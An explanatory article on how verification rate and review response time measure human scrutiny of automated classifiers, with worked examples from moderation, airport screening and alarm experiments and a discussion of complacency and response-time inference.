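# Verification Rate and Review Response Time as Measures of Human Scrutiny of Automated Classifiers

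## How people oversee an automated classifier, and what gets measured

An automated classifier assigns each item it receives to a category. It may sort social media posts into those to keep and those to remove, or airport bags into those to clear and those to search. Organisations use classifiers when they have more items than their staff can look at. Because classifiers make mistakes, organisations often appoint a reviewer, a person who can uphold or override the classifier's decisions.

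Software can easily log the verification rate, which is the share of the classifier's decisions that the reviewer chooses to inspect, and the review response time, which is the time from when the reviewer opens an item to when they give a verdict. Managers, auditors and researchers treat figures like these as signs of scrutiny, meaning how far the reviewer tests a decision against the evidence, and often as signs of trust too.

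### From label to verdict

*When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) describes a model for the Duolingo English Test, an exam that people take at home. The model measures the rhythm of a test taker's typing (how long each key stays down and how long the gaps last) and flags sessions in which the person seems to be copying text. The flag has no effect by itself. A trained proctor watches the recording for signs of copying, such as irregular eye movements, and then accepts or rejects the flag. At the threshold the researchers chose for their experiment, the model flags about 1% of the test takers who were not copying.

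Most review tasks follow the same steps. The classifier labels an item, and the reviewer sees the label and either accepts it without opening the item or opens the item, which counts as an inspection. A reviewer who opens the item looks at the evidence, then upholds or overrides the label. Duolingo's proctors don't have the option of accepting a label without inspection, because their instructions require them to look at the video.

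Many systems add an earlier step in which software decides what a person sees. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models content moderation with an AI model that labels each new post, decides whether to queue it for human review, and picks the next post to show when a reviewer becomes free. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, propose a simpler rule with two cut-offs on the classifier's confidence score. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, for instance, the system removes a post that scores 0.97 for "harmful", leaves up one that scores 0.02, and sends a person only the posts that score between the cut-offs. The share of posts that reach a person under such a rule is not a verification rate, because the cut-offs, rather than the reviewer, determine which posts get reviewed.

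### What the log holds

Suppose a reviewer works through ten posts and may accept any label without opening the post. A good log records when each post appeared on screen, when the reviewer opened it (if they did), and when they gave a verdict. Times are in minutes and seconds from the start of the session.

| Post | Label | Shown | Opened | Verdict | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | remove | 0:00 | – | accepted unseen, 0:02 | – |
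| 2 | remove | 0:02 | 0:04 | upheld, 0:07 | 3 s |
| 3 | keep | 0:07 | – | accepted unseen, 0:08 | – |
| 4 | keep | 0:08 | – | accepted unseen, 0:10 | – |
| 5 | remove | 0:10 | 0:13 | overridden, 0:25 | 12 s |
| 6 | keep | 0:25 | – | accepted unseen, 0:26 | – |
| 7 | remove | 0:26 | 0:28 | upheld, 0:33 | 5 s |
| 8 | keep | 0:33 | – | accepted unseen, 0:35 | – |
| 9 | remove | 0:35 | 0:39 | upheld, 1:19 | 40 s |
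| 10 | keep | 1:19 | – | accepted unseen, 1:20 | – |

The reviewer opened four posts out of ten, so the verification rate is 40%. The four review response times are 3, 5, 12 and 40 seconds. Their median is 8.5 seconds, halfway between 5 and 12, and their mean is 15 seconds. Post 9, which took 40 seconds, accounts for most of the gap between the mean and the median. If the reviewer had finished with it after 20 seconds, the mean would have dropped to 10 seconds and the median would have stayed the same. The log doesn't show whether the reviewer spent those 40 seconds reading or doing something else.

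The six posts that the reviewer accepted unseen have no review response time. It is tempting to enter them as zeros and average over all ten posts, which gives 60 ÷ 10 = 6 seconds. But that figure blends the two measures, since it is the product of the verification rate and the mean review response time:

0.40 × 15 s = 6 s

A reviewer who opens all ten posts and spends 6 seconds on each has the same average review time, 6 seconds per post, as one who studies a single post for a minute and lets the other nine through without opening them.

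Total review time and time per item can move in opposite directions. This happened among radio astronomy reviewers who check candidate signals in a search for brief bursts of radio waves with the Very Long Baseline Array, a network of telescopes. *A Machine Learning Classifier for Fast Radio Burst Detection at the VLBA* (2016) reports surveys of six of these reviewers from before and after a classifier began hiding candidates it had tagged as pulsars or artifacts. Their average reviewing time fell from 32 minutes a week to 16, while their time per candidate rose from 5.4 seconds to 10.2. The weekly total alone would suggest that attention had halved. The reviewers estimated these times rather than logging them, but taken at face value, the estimates imply that a reviewer went from roughly 350 candidates a week to fewer than 100.

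### Where the clock starts and what counts as a look

Both definitions depend on choices that aren't clear from the figure alone. If timing starts when a post appears rather than when the reviewer opens it, the four times in the example become 5, 7, 15 and 44 seconds. In medicine, *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced a measure of this kind for the pop-up warnings that interrupt clinicians as they prescribe drugs. Timing starts when the pop-up appears, because clinicians don't choose to open it.

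Other records cover a much longer period. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of content moderation queues, uses job records that include the turnaround time, the classifier's score, the severity of the content and whether automation was involved. Turnaround time normally includes the wait in the queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a measure of how companies review their AI agents' activity. It divides the elapsed time into the periods from the agent's action to an automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. Delays in any of these periods provide a good deal of information about staffing, but the minutes a person spent on the evidence do not appear separately.

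*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a survey by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), uses "decision time" for how long a person takes to decide about the automation's advice and "response time" for how long a person takes to react to an event such as an alarm. Review response time, despite its name, is much closer to decision time. The difference matters because researchers usually read a short decision time as trust, but they have read a long response time as trust, on the theory that a trusting operator has stopped paying attention and needs time to catch up.

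The verification rate depends on which event counts as an inspection. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) uses the term "verification rates" for how often people looked at the references that chatbots attach to their answers. With ChatGPT, people hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Counting hovers rather than clicks therefore nearly doubles the rate, though hovering can bring up only a short preview, and it is debatable whether seeing a preview counts as looking at the evidence.

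The verification rate depends just as much on its denominator. In the ten-post example, the reviewer opened four of the five posts labelled "remove" and none of the five labelled "keep", so the rate is 80% for "remove", 0% for "keep" and 40% overall. If an automated monitor clears most items without human involvement, the rate over everything it processed will be very small even where people open every item it flags. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives an example of such a small share, with less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaching dedicated human safety review.

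### Optional and mandatory review

The ten-post example illustrates optional review, in which the reviewer may accept a decision without opening the item. Under mandatory review, the reviewer must open every item, as Duolingo's proctors must do with every flag.

When checking is optional, people differ widely in how much they do. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with the help of a chatbot and were free to consult other sources. 82 participants did so on all six questions and 63 on none, with fewer at each number in between, so an average describes few of them. They were looking up information rather than overseeing a classifier, but an average can misdescribe a team of reviewers in the same way.

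When review is mandatory, the verification rate is 100% for every reviewer, however carefully they look, so review time is the only one of the two measures that can still vary. People who run such reviews do rely on it. In *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (2023), reviewers each received the same number of images and checked the codes a model had assigned to those images. Their review times showed no clear trend over the project, and the researchers inferred that label quality had also held steady. That inference assumes that reviewers speed up when their attention fades, which steady review times cannot establish.

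*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes the opposite case. Some of the five people in its pilot study finished so quickly that the researchers suspected "shallow review behavior", so they added a compulsory field for justifying each decision. This is a sensible fix, but it changes the measure, because the recorded time then includes typing.

Researchers can record whether people check an automated system's output separately from how long they take. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logged whether participants followed the links that a language model supplied or ran their own searches, and separately recorded the time they spent on each question. That time is not a review response time, because it covers every question, including those that participants answered without checking anything. To get a review response time, an analyst would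 have to include only the questions that participants checked and measure from the start of the check.

### Words for what reviewers do and think

Kohn and colleagues, using a definition from earlier work, describe trust as the attitude that automation will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, use this possibility of loss to separate trust from confidence, since someone with little to lose from a classifier's errors may be confident in it without trusting it with anything important.

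Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a classifier's decision, whatever the reason. A reviewer may rely on a classifier because they trust it, or because four hundred items are waiting. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured trust and reliance separately in their experiment. They asked people how much they trusted the AI's advice, and measured reliance by how often people agreed with the advice and how often they switched to it.

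Automation bias means accepting an automated decision instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. The EU's AI Act names it in its article on human oversight. Complacency means checking less than the system's error rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes a dispute over how to recognise it. Some researchers diagnose complacency only after an operator has missed an error, which comes close to defining the cause by its effect. Others compare the operator's rate of checking with an optimal rate. The second approach is sounder, but it requires someone to work out the optimal rate before a verification rate of, say, 40% can be judged complacent or diligent.

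A classifier that looks for harmful items can raise a false alarm, which flags a harmless item such as an honest test taker's session, or make a miss, which lets a harmful item pass. Which of these errors a reviewer can correct depends on which items they open. The reviewer in the ten-post example opened only posts labelled "remove", so they could have corrected a false alarm but not a miss, because any harmful post the classifier missed would have been labelled "keep".

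The override rate is the share of the classifier's decisions that the reviewer changes, which is one in ten in the example. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts for physicians. Ten reported an override rate, while only two reported alert response time. Hospital figures need some care because an override there can mean only that a physician dismissed the alert, possibly without reading it.

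The detection rate is the share of the classifier's errors that the reviewer catches. It comes closest to measuring what most people want from oversight, but it is also the hardest measure to obtain, because someone must know which decisions were wrong. One way to solve this is to plant seeded errors, which are decisions known to be wrong, among the real ones. Belzak and colleagues did this by mixing faked copying flags into the proctors' ordinary work without telling them.

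Guidance on oversight tends to call for several of these figures together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with software that generative models write and test, compares the median review time with the time available for the decision, and the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It treats an operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors as not reviewing at all, although a careful operator may encounter no errors over a short run. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes override frequency, the error detection rate and operators' average reaction time, but not the share of decisions that operators open.

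### Why anyone reads these figures as scrutiny

*Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, a study of people supervising automated systems, says that operators who trust a system too little spend extra effort verifying what it reports, while those who trust it too much become less watchful. Kohn and colleagues also report that verification is interpreted as a sign of distrust. They add that workload and risk affect how much people check, and that some evidence shows people checking more when they have too little else to do.

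The verification rate records whether a check began, and the review response time records how long it lasted. The two measures may lead to different conclusions about the same person. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with AI-generated search answers, higher trust scores were associated with less time spent but more clicks. The trusting participants would therefore seem careless if scrutiny were measured by time, but thorough if it were measured by clicks.

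Neither measure shows what the check achieved. Participants in the same experiment spent longer on their first task when the answer came with references, some of which were invalid. The researchers expected the extra effort to help people notice the invalid references, but found that these did not significantly lower trust in the answer.

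## Verification rate and what the choice to inspect shows

Reviewers often treat flagged items very differently from unflagged ones, so a single verification rate covering both can change even when the reviewer's habits don't. Suppose a classifier at an airport sorts 1,000 bags on Monday and flags 50. The reviewer opens the X-ray images of 45 of the flagged bags and 19 of the 950 cleared bags. Overnight, a manager makes the classifier more sensitive, and on Tuesday it flags 200 of another 1,000 bags. The reviewer still opens images at the same rate within each group.

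| Images opened | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged bags | 45 of 50 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Unflagged bags | 19 of 950 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All bags | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) | 196 of 1,000 (19.6%) |

The overall rate triples, but the separate rates for flagged and unflagged bags do not change. Anyone who compared the two days on the overall rate alone might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become more diligent.

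Another version of the measure is the share of the necessary evidence that the reviewer consulted during inspections. Suppose each bag has two X-ray views and a sound decision needs both. If the reviewer looked at both views for 16 of Monday's 64 bags and at one view for the other 48, they consulted 80 of the 128 views, or 62.5%. Analysts rarely have this figure, because someone must first list the evidence that each decision needs. This is much harder for a sarcastic post than for a bag with two X-ray views, because the reviewer may need the thread above the post, the account's history, or knowledge of a football rivalry.

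Research on alarms gives a good reason to keep the flagged and unflagged rates separate. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which operators who met frequent misses monitored the automation more often, while operators who met many false alarms spent time verifying alarms before acting on them. Alarm researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and accepting silence as a sign that all is well "reliance", although reliance on a classifier in the wider sense covers both. The two behaviours are not fully independent. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites several experiments in which false alarms also changed how people treated silence.

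### What operators checked and what they needed to check

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey directly measured the share of necessary evidence that students checked. They analysed data from 23 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could test the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading appeared only when a student clicked on it and vanished after ten seconds, so the log captured every request.

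For each diagnosis, the researchers identified the readings needed to confirm it. A student's score was the fraction of those readings they opened before ordering the repair. A score of 0 meant the student had accepted the diagnosis without checking it, and 1 meant they had opened all the relevant readings.

During training, the researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. Half of the students also saw it miss two of the ten training faults. The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid diagnosed the first nine correctly, gave no diagnosis for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

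The students opened an average of 60% of the readings they needed over the first nine faults. When they then received a false diagnosis, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair. These students had opened 49% of the relevant readings during the nine correct diagnoses, compared with 89% for those who caught the false one. Because these rates were measured before the error, they are more useful than a judgment of carelessness made afterwards. However, only about six students caught the error, so the rates are a weak basis for a general rule. Students who understood the system better may have known both which readings to open and what they meant, in which case opening more readings would have done little to help the others. About a fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed.

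Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking experiments whose results are consistent with the difference in scores. Operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process.

Seeing the aid miss faults in training had a strong but narrow effect. While the aid was silent, students who had seen misses requested about 19 readings a minute, against 14 for students who had only been warned. At the first real miss, 18% of the students who had seen misses failed to respond in time, against 80% of those who had only been warned. At the second miss, the rates were 18% and 22%, so the warned students seem to have learned from one real miss what the others had learned in training. But when the aid did offer a diagnosis, both groups consulted the same share of the evidence and accepted the false diagnosis about equally often.

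An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, used false diagnoses in training instead of misses. Students who had encountered false diagnoses in training went on to check diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not check more while the aid was silent. Together, the experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the function they saw fail. An organisation that trains its reviewers on false alarms can therefore expect them to open more flagged items, which would raise the overall verification rate, but it has little reason to expect them to find more of the harmful items that the classifier clears.

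### How often people cross-check an alarm

The experiments by Manzey and colleagues come closer to ordinary classifier review, because their participants judged one labelled item after another. In a simulated chemical plant, a control system marked each container of product as good or faulty, and students decided whether to let it pass or send it for rework. Meanwhile, they did mental arithmetic to order chemicals and earned points for both tasks.

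The control system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers kept those rates fixed and varied how many containers were faulty, so the share of alarms that were correct was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group of students. A classifier whose alarms are mostly correct in one workplace can therefore produce mostly false alarms in another where faults are rarer.

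In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 whose alarms were right at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and it made some sense here, because a student whose alarms were 90% false would be right nine times out of ten by ignoring them all.

In the second experiment, 80 other students could check the raw data by calling up a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the label was right. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do arithmetic. The researchers expected students to check most often when half the alarms were right, because the label was least informative then, and less often as the share of correct alarms approached none or all.

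Students checked most alarms in every group where between 10% and 70% of alarms were right, with no significant difference between those groups. They checked markedly less only in the group where 90% were right. Drnec and colleagues cite a similar threshold from other work, in which operators spent excessive time monitoring once fewer than about 75% of alarms were right. The cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms after many false ones, almost disappeared. In the groups with the least reliable alarms, only two students ignored more than half of them in the second block of trials.

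Whether their alarms were 90% right or 90% wrong, students who chose the likelier answer without checking would be wrong one time in ten. Those with mostly correct alarms usually took that risk, while those with mostly wrong alarms usually checked, although both kinds of mistake carried the same points penalty. Manzey and colleagues conclude that people tolerate the risk of a needless rework much more readily than the risk of letting a faulty container through. A verification rate therefore depends partly on which error the reviewer most wants to avoid, and two reviewers with identical beliefs about a classifier may open very different numbers of items.

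Students also checked containers that the system had passed, and they did so more often as the share of correct passes fell. Even the drop from 98% to 93% produced a significant increase, so a few misses may be enough to raise the rate at which people check unflagged items. But these students knew about the misses, because they had practised with feedback and the researchers had given them a table of how often the system was right and wrong. Reviewers in ordinary work seldom get such a table, and what they check depends on the error rate they believe the system has, which may be far from the true one.

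In the third experiment, 60 students had to examine both temperature and pressure, which raised the time for a check to about 14 seconds. The researchers expected this to reduce checking, but found only a slight, non-significant trend in that direction. Three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. The fourth experiment increased the students' workload by also having them open and close a sequence of valves. Unlike the longer check, the added workload changed how much access to the data prevented the cry-wolf effect.

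Other research suggests that competing work matters a great deal. In one experiment that Merritt and colleagues review, operators who had several tasks at once were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. When they had only the automated system to watch, its reliability made no difference to their complacency. A manager who sees a verification rate fall should look at what else the reviewer had to do that week before deciding that the reviewer's attitude has changed.

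These results carry over to a moderation team only to a limited extent. The participants were students, each block covered 100 containers and lasted about 15 minutes, and a completed check always revealed the truth. Evidence about a post or a photograph is seldom that conclusive, so a reviewer who has opened fifty items without becoming surer about them may reasonably open fewer.

### Why a low rate is not complacency in itself

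Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that complacency should be judged against a norm, the optimal rate of checking. Bahner and colleagues followed this approach when they listed the readings that each diagnosis required.

Suppose a classifier makes one error in 10,000 items, with the errors scattered at random. If each inspection takes 15 seconds, a reviewer will spend an average of nearly 42 hours, about a full working week, for each error they come across. That isn't worth doing for a classifier that sorts holiday photographs into albums, where inspecting one photograph in a thousand is enough. It may be worth doing for one that screens luggage for explosives. The right verification rate depends on how much harm an error does and how much work an inspection takes, as well as on how often the classifier is wrong.

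The same classifier illustrates why missed errors are poor evidence of complacency. Suppose the best policy is to inspect one item in ten, chosen at random. A reviewer who follows this policy will miss about nine in ten errors, and an investigator who later finds one of them would be wrong to blame the reviewer's attention. A reviewer who inspects nothing still has about a 90% chance of missing no errors in 1,000 items, because there may be none to find (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905).

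Moray and Inagaki's approach is also difficult to apply, because a reviewer needs the classifier's error rate to calculate the right verification rate, and finding the error rate takes a lot of inspection. To be 95% confident that the classifier errs less than once in 10,000 items, a reviewer would have to open about 30,000 randomly chosen items and find no errors. Until somebody has done this work, a reviewer who verifies very few items is relying on the supplier's untested claim about the error rate, which may be true.

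The container experiment allows a rough comparison with an ideal rate because it scored students' actions in points. A correct decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and a correct order of chemicals earned 1.5. When 10% of alarms were correct, each block of 100 containers produced about 42 alarms, 4 of them correct. A student who ignored all 42 would have earned 68 points from them, and one who checked all 42 would have earned 84.

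That is a gain of 16 points. Students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms also completed about 14 fewer orders per block than their counterparts who could not check, and so lost about 21 points. In the 10% group, then, checking nearly everything probably lost slightly more points than it gained. This estimate is crude because it applies an average over three groups to one of them and compares different students across experiments. Where half the alarms were right, students who guessed could expect to earn about nothing from their alarms, while those who checked them all would have earned over 100 points, and the points lost on arithmetic were trivial by comparison.

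Students in these two groups checked at similarly high rates. This worked very well for one group but was slightly wasteful for the other, which Manzey and colleagues describe as "over-checking". Comparing a verification rate with a norm can therefore show that a high rate is excessive, just as it can justify a low one.

The norm also depends on what an analyst puts into the model. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way for operators to divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task among several. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This is surprising because reliability matters a good deal in the photograph and luggage examples. Two analysts who started from such different models could easily disagree about whether the same operator was complacent.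 Applying the model to data from earlier experiments showed a higher monitoring cost among participants whose automation had constant, high reliability. That cost covers the whole pattern of attention, so an operator can raise it by looking too often as well as too rarely.

Merritt and colleagues note that operators may be acting rationally when they turn from a reliable automated task to manual work that needs them. The shift still delays the discovery of any failure in the automated task. A reviewer with four hundred items and other duties shouldn't take all the blame for that delay, because whoever set the workload effectively set the verification rate too.

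### Opening everything, and opening only the doubtful items

Some reviewers open every item and close it at once. Their logged verification rate is 100% even though they have checked nothing, because ordinary software records that an item was opened but not whether the reviewer examined it. Reviewers have a motive to work this way when a manager sets a target for the rate or when the software won't accept a verdict on an unopened item.

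The way a system presents its evidence can expose some of this behaviour. In the container experiments, the heat image took two seconds to appear, so a student who closed the check before then could not have seen it. In the spacecraft simulation, students had to request each reading separately, so a student who confirmed the alarm and moved on to the repair without requesting any would have scored zero for evidence consulted. A student could still request every reading and ignore them all.

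Putting the evidence in front of people doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Merritt and colleagues mention two attempts to correct complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the operator's screen, and neither worked. This is a serious objection to requiring reviewers to open the evidence as a safeguard, since software can't make them examine it.

A spot-checker who opens only doubtful items may catch more errors than a reviewer who has a much higher verification rate but picks items at random. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts and gets 20 wrong, and 15 of those errors are among the 50 posts it labels with low confidence. A spot-checker who opens only those 50 has a verification rate of 5% and could catch 15 of the 20 errors. A reviewer who opened 50 posts at random would come across one error on average, and would have to open 750 to come across 15.

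Selective checking works only if the reviewer has some sign of which items are doubtful, such as a confidence score or experience of the classifier's weak spots. The students in the container experiments had no such sign. All the alarms looked alike and came in random order, so students who checked some alarms and obeyed others could not pick out the false ones and were in effect checking at random. In the 90% group, the students made the right decision on 87% of alarms. They would have done slightly better by obeying every alarm, so some must have ignored true alarms or run out of time.

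The spot-checker's weakness is that they never open the other 950 posts, five of which the classifier labeled wrongly with high confidence. They will therefore never see evidence against their belief that confident labels are safe. If the classifier begins to make more confident mistakes, perhaps because users have invented a new slang term, the spot-checker's verification rate will stay at 5% and their record will look as good as before.

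If the spot-checker also opened 50 of the 950 confident posts at random each day, they would have about a one-in-four chance of coming across at least one of the five errors on any given day, and could expect to come across about five in 20 working days. The overall verification rate would rise only from 5% to 10%. If the log recorded why the reviewer opened each post, an analyst could pick out the random checks and use them to estimate how often the confident labels are wrong.

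### How many errors the rate allows a reviewer to catch

A reviewer who works item by item can catch errors only in the items they inspect, so they can't catch more errors than the number of items they inspect. If a classifier makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions and the reviewer inspects 200 of those decisions, they can catch at most 200 errors, a detection rate of 40%. They would reach that rate only if every decision they inspected was wrong. If they chose the 200 at random, they could expect the sample to include about 10 errors, or 2% of the total, which is the same as the verification rate.

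If the classifier made only 50 errors, the 200 inspections could cover them all, so the verification rate would not limit the detection rate. Random selection would still reach only about one of them (2%). A reviewer can therefore have a low verification rate and a very high detection rate if errors are rare and the reviewer knows where to look. Checking whether this reviewer does requires knowing how many errors were among the items they did not open.

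Separate rates for flagged and unflagged items give tighter limits, since only the unflagged rate affects how many of the classifier's misses a reviewer can find. On Monday at the airport, the reviewer opened 19 of the 950 cleared bags. If ten of the 950 contained something prohibited each day and the reviewer chose 19 at random, they would open one of the ten about once every five days, even if they also opened 90% of the flagged bags.

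These limits concern errors that the reviewer has a chance to catch. The detection rate may fall well below them because some people open the right item, look at the evidence and still uphold a wrong label, as several of the students did with the false diagnosis.

The limits also stop applying once a reviewer does more than correct single items. Suppose a moderator inspects 1% of posts and notices that the classifier has removed a post that quoted a racist slur to condemn it. Restoring only that post corrects one error. If the moderator also reports this kind of error and an engineer searches for similar removals, the team may restore hundreds of posts that no reviewer opened, and the verification rate will still be 1%.

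## Review response time and what a long or short review shows

Suppose an airport classifier flags two bags. One screener is slow to open the first bag's X-ray image but then decides quickly. A colleague opens the second bag's image almost immediately and studies it.

| | Flag to opening | Opening to verdict | Flag to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screener | 50 s | 10 s | 60 s |
| Second screener | 10 s | 50 s | 60 s |

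Researchers have called all three of these intervals "response time", but only the middle column shows the review response time. The choice of interval matters because researchers treat both a slow reaction to an event and a quick decision as signs of trust. By both measures, the first screener trusts the classifier and the second doesn't, yet their times from flag to verdict are identical. If trust lengthens the reaction and shortens the decision, we can't infer the level of trust from the total time.

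The evidence that a slow reaction indicates trust is also weaker. Kohn and colleagues found mixed results and note that some researchers advise caution with the measure. In a workplace, the wait before opening also includes the time the screener needed to finish the previous bag, which depends more on staffing than on trust.

In most experiments, the item appears already open, with the automated advice beside it. No time passes between the flag and the opening, and the time to a verdict is much like the review response time under mandatory review. Under optional review, the times also depend on which items the reviewer opens, since someone who opens only difficult ones will have longer times for that reason alone.

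### What fills the time

Suppose a moderator spends 60 seconds on a post that a classifier labelled as harassment. They read the post (10 seconds), open the thread to see what it replies to (15 seconds) and compare it with the policy on harassment (8 seconds). By then they have decided to override the label, but they hesitate for 5 seconds because overrides go to a supervisor. A message from a colleague takes up the other 22 seconds.

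The moderator spent only 33 of the 60 seconds testing the label against the evidence. The logged time would be the same if the moderator had spent 55 seconds reading and 5 deciding.

These parts of the review time also change for different reasons. A longer post takes longer to read, a vague policy takes longer to apply, and a strict supervisor makes moderators hesitate. If an engineer placed the thread next to the post, the moderator might find the context in 5 seconds instead of 15. The average review time would fall, even though the moderator would see the same evidence.

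Some experiments record more than total review time. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey had participants in a simulated screening task move the mouse to uncover an X-ray image one part at a time. This let them track how much of each image a participant had uncovered before deciding. The method helps separate search from idle time, but it changes the task, because an airport screener sees the whole bag at once.

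In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured effort in an online fact-checking experiment by how long participants spent on each statement, whether they clicked a link to a Google search, and whether they reported using an outside source. Participants clicked the link for 36% of statements but reported using an outside source for 64%. Many presumably searched in another window, so counting only clicks would have underestimated how much they looked up.

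Idle time is harder to remove. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the top and bottom 5% of times with the values at those cut-offs. This stops a lunch break from distorting the average, but it would not correct for the moderator's 22-second interruption, which falls well within the ordinary range.

### Why a hard item takes longer without more care

Psychologists often describe a choice between two answers as a gradual build-up of evidence. The person takes in small pieces of evidence one at a time, some of them misleading, and keeps a running tally of which answer each piece favours. When one answer leads by a large enough margin, the person stops and gives that answer.

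The best-known version is the drift-diffusion model, in which the tally drifts towards the right answer at an average speed while random noise pushes it back and forth. Its main quantities are:

- the drift rate, which is how quickly the evidence favours the right answer, and is higher for easier items;
- the boundary, which is how large a lead the person requires before deciding, and is higher for more cautious people;
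- the starting point, which may already favour one answer;
- the non-decision time, which covers everything else, such as seeing the item and pressing the button.

A simplified model with separate clues shows how a post's ambiguity and a moderator's caution interact. Suppose a moderator picks up one clue every two seconds, and 80% of the clues point to the right verdict in an obvious post, compared with 60% in an ambiguous one. A hasty moderator decides as soon as one verdict leads by three clues, while a careful one waits for a lead of five.

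If each clue is right with probability *p* and the moderator stops at a lead of *k*, the probability of a correct verdict is

P = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

and the average number of clues is *k*(2P − 1) / (2*p* − 1). For the hasty moderator and the ambiguous post, P = 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064) ≈ 0.77. The average number of clues is 3 × 0.543 / 0.2 ≈ 8.1, which takes about 16 seconds.

| | Obvious post | Ambiguous post |
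|---|---|---|
| Hasty moderator (lead of 3) | 9.7 s, 98% correct | 16.3 s, 77% correct |
| Careful moderator (lead of 5) | 16.6 s, 99.9% correct | 38.4 s, 88% correct |

The hasty moderator spends longer on the ambiguous post than on the obvious one, even though they require the same amount of evidence for both. A review of about 16 seconds could come from a hasty moderator with an ambiguous post, who will be wrong almost a quarter of the time, or from a careful moderator with an obvious post, who will almost never be wrong. An analyst who doesn't know how hard the post was can't tell which it was.

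The model can include the classifier's label as a head start. Suppose the hasty moderator trusts the classifier enough to begin each review with one clue already counted in favor of its label. On ambiguous posts, they then take an average of 12.8 seconds and are right 88% of the time when the label is correct, but take 16.5 seconds and are right 61% of the time when it is wrong. The extra time comes from overcoming the head start, since the moderator is no more careful when the label is wrong.

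*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) describes a computational model of people using an aid to look for conflicts between aircraft. The model distinguishes an aid that serves as an adviser from one that more directly triggers the response. A short review may therefore mean that the reviewer treated the label as a trigger and had barely begun to consider the evidence, or that they treated it as advice and the evidence agreed with it.

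Researchers can estimate a person's boundary and drift rate by fitting such a model to the times and accuracy of many decisions. To do this for its reviewers, an organisation would need to know which of their verdicts were right, and it seldom does. Psychologists built these models mainly for choices that take a second or two, so the models are only a rough guide to a review in which someone reads ten pages and looks up a rule.

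### Inferring a mental process from a time

A review can take a long time because the reviewer was careful or for other reasons. A manager who concludes from the length alone that the reviewer was careful is making what psychologists call a reverse inference, reasoning backwards from an effect to only one of its possible causes.

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed that inferring how people decide from how quickly they decide can mislead. Some psychologists had timed people's choices and assumed that the faster type of choice was the intuitive one. Krajbich and colleagues reanalysed data from two experiments on such choices. After controlling for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other, they found no evidence that either type of choice was systematically faster. People decided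 quickly when the choice was easy for them. By changing the options in a well-known experiment, the team could also make the apparent difference in speed appear or disappear as they predicted.

This argument was part of a dispute about dual-process theories, which divide thinking into automatic and deliberate kinds. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on the critique, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) describe the rival explanation as based on sequential sampling models, which include drift-diffusion models.

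Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) make a related argument in *Fairness is intuitive*, a commentary on a paper of the same name that had used decision times to argue that people are fair by intuition. They accept that intuitive decisions are fast, but point out that a fast decision need not be intuitive. Similarly, an inattentive reviewer may well finish quickly, but a reviewer may also finish quickly because the case is clear.

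It also matters whether a time is short in itself or only shorter than another. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* points out that the faster of two groups may still be taking long enough to deliberate. If a moderator's median time on short posts falls from 60 seconds to 40, they may still have plenty of time to read each one. A fall from 6 seconds to 4 is proportionally the same but much more worrying.

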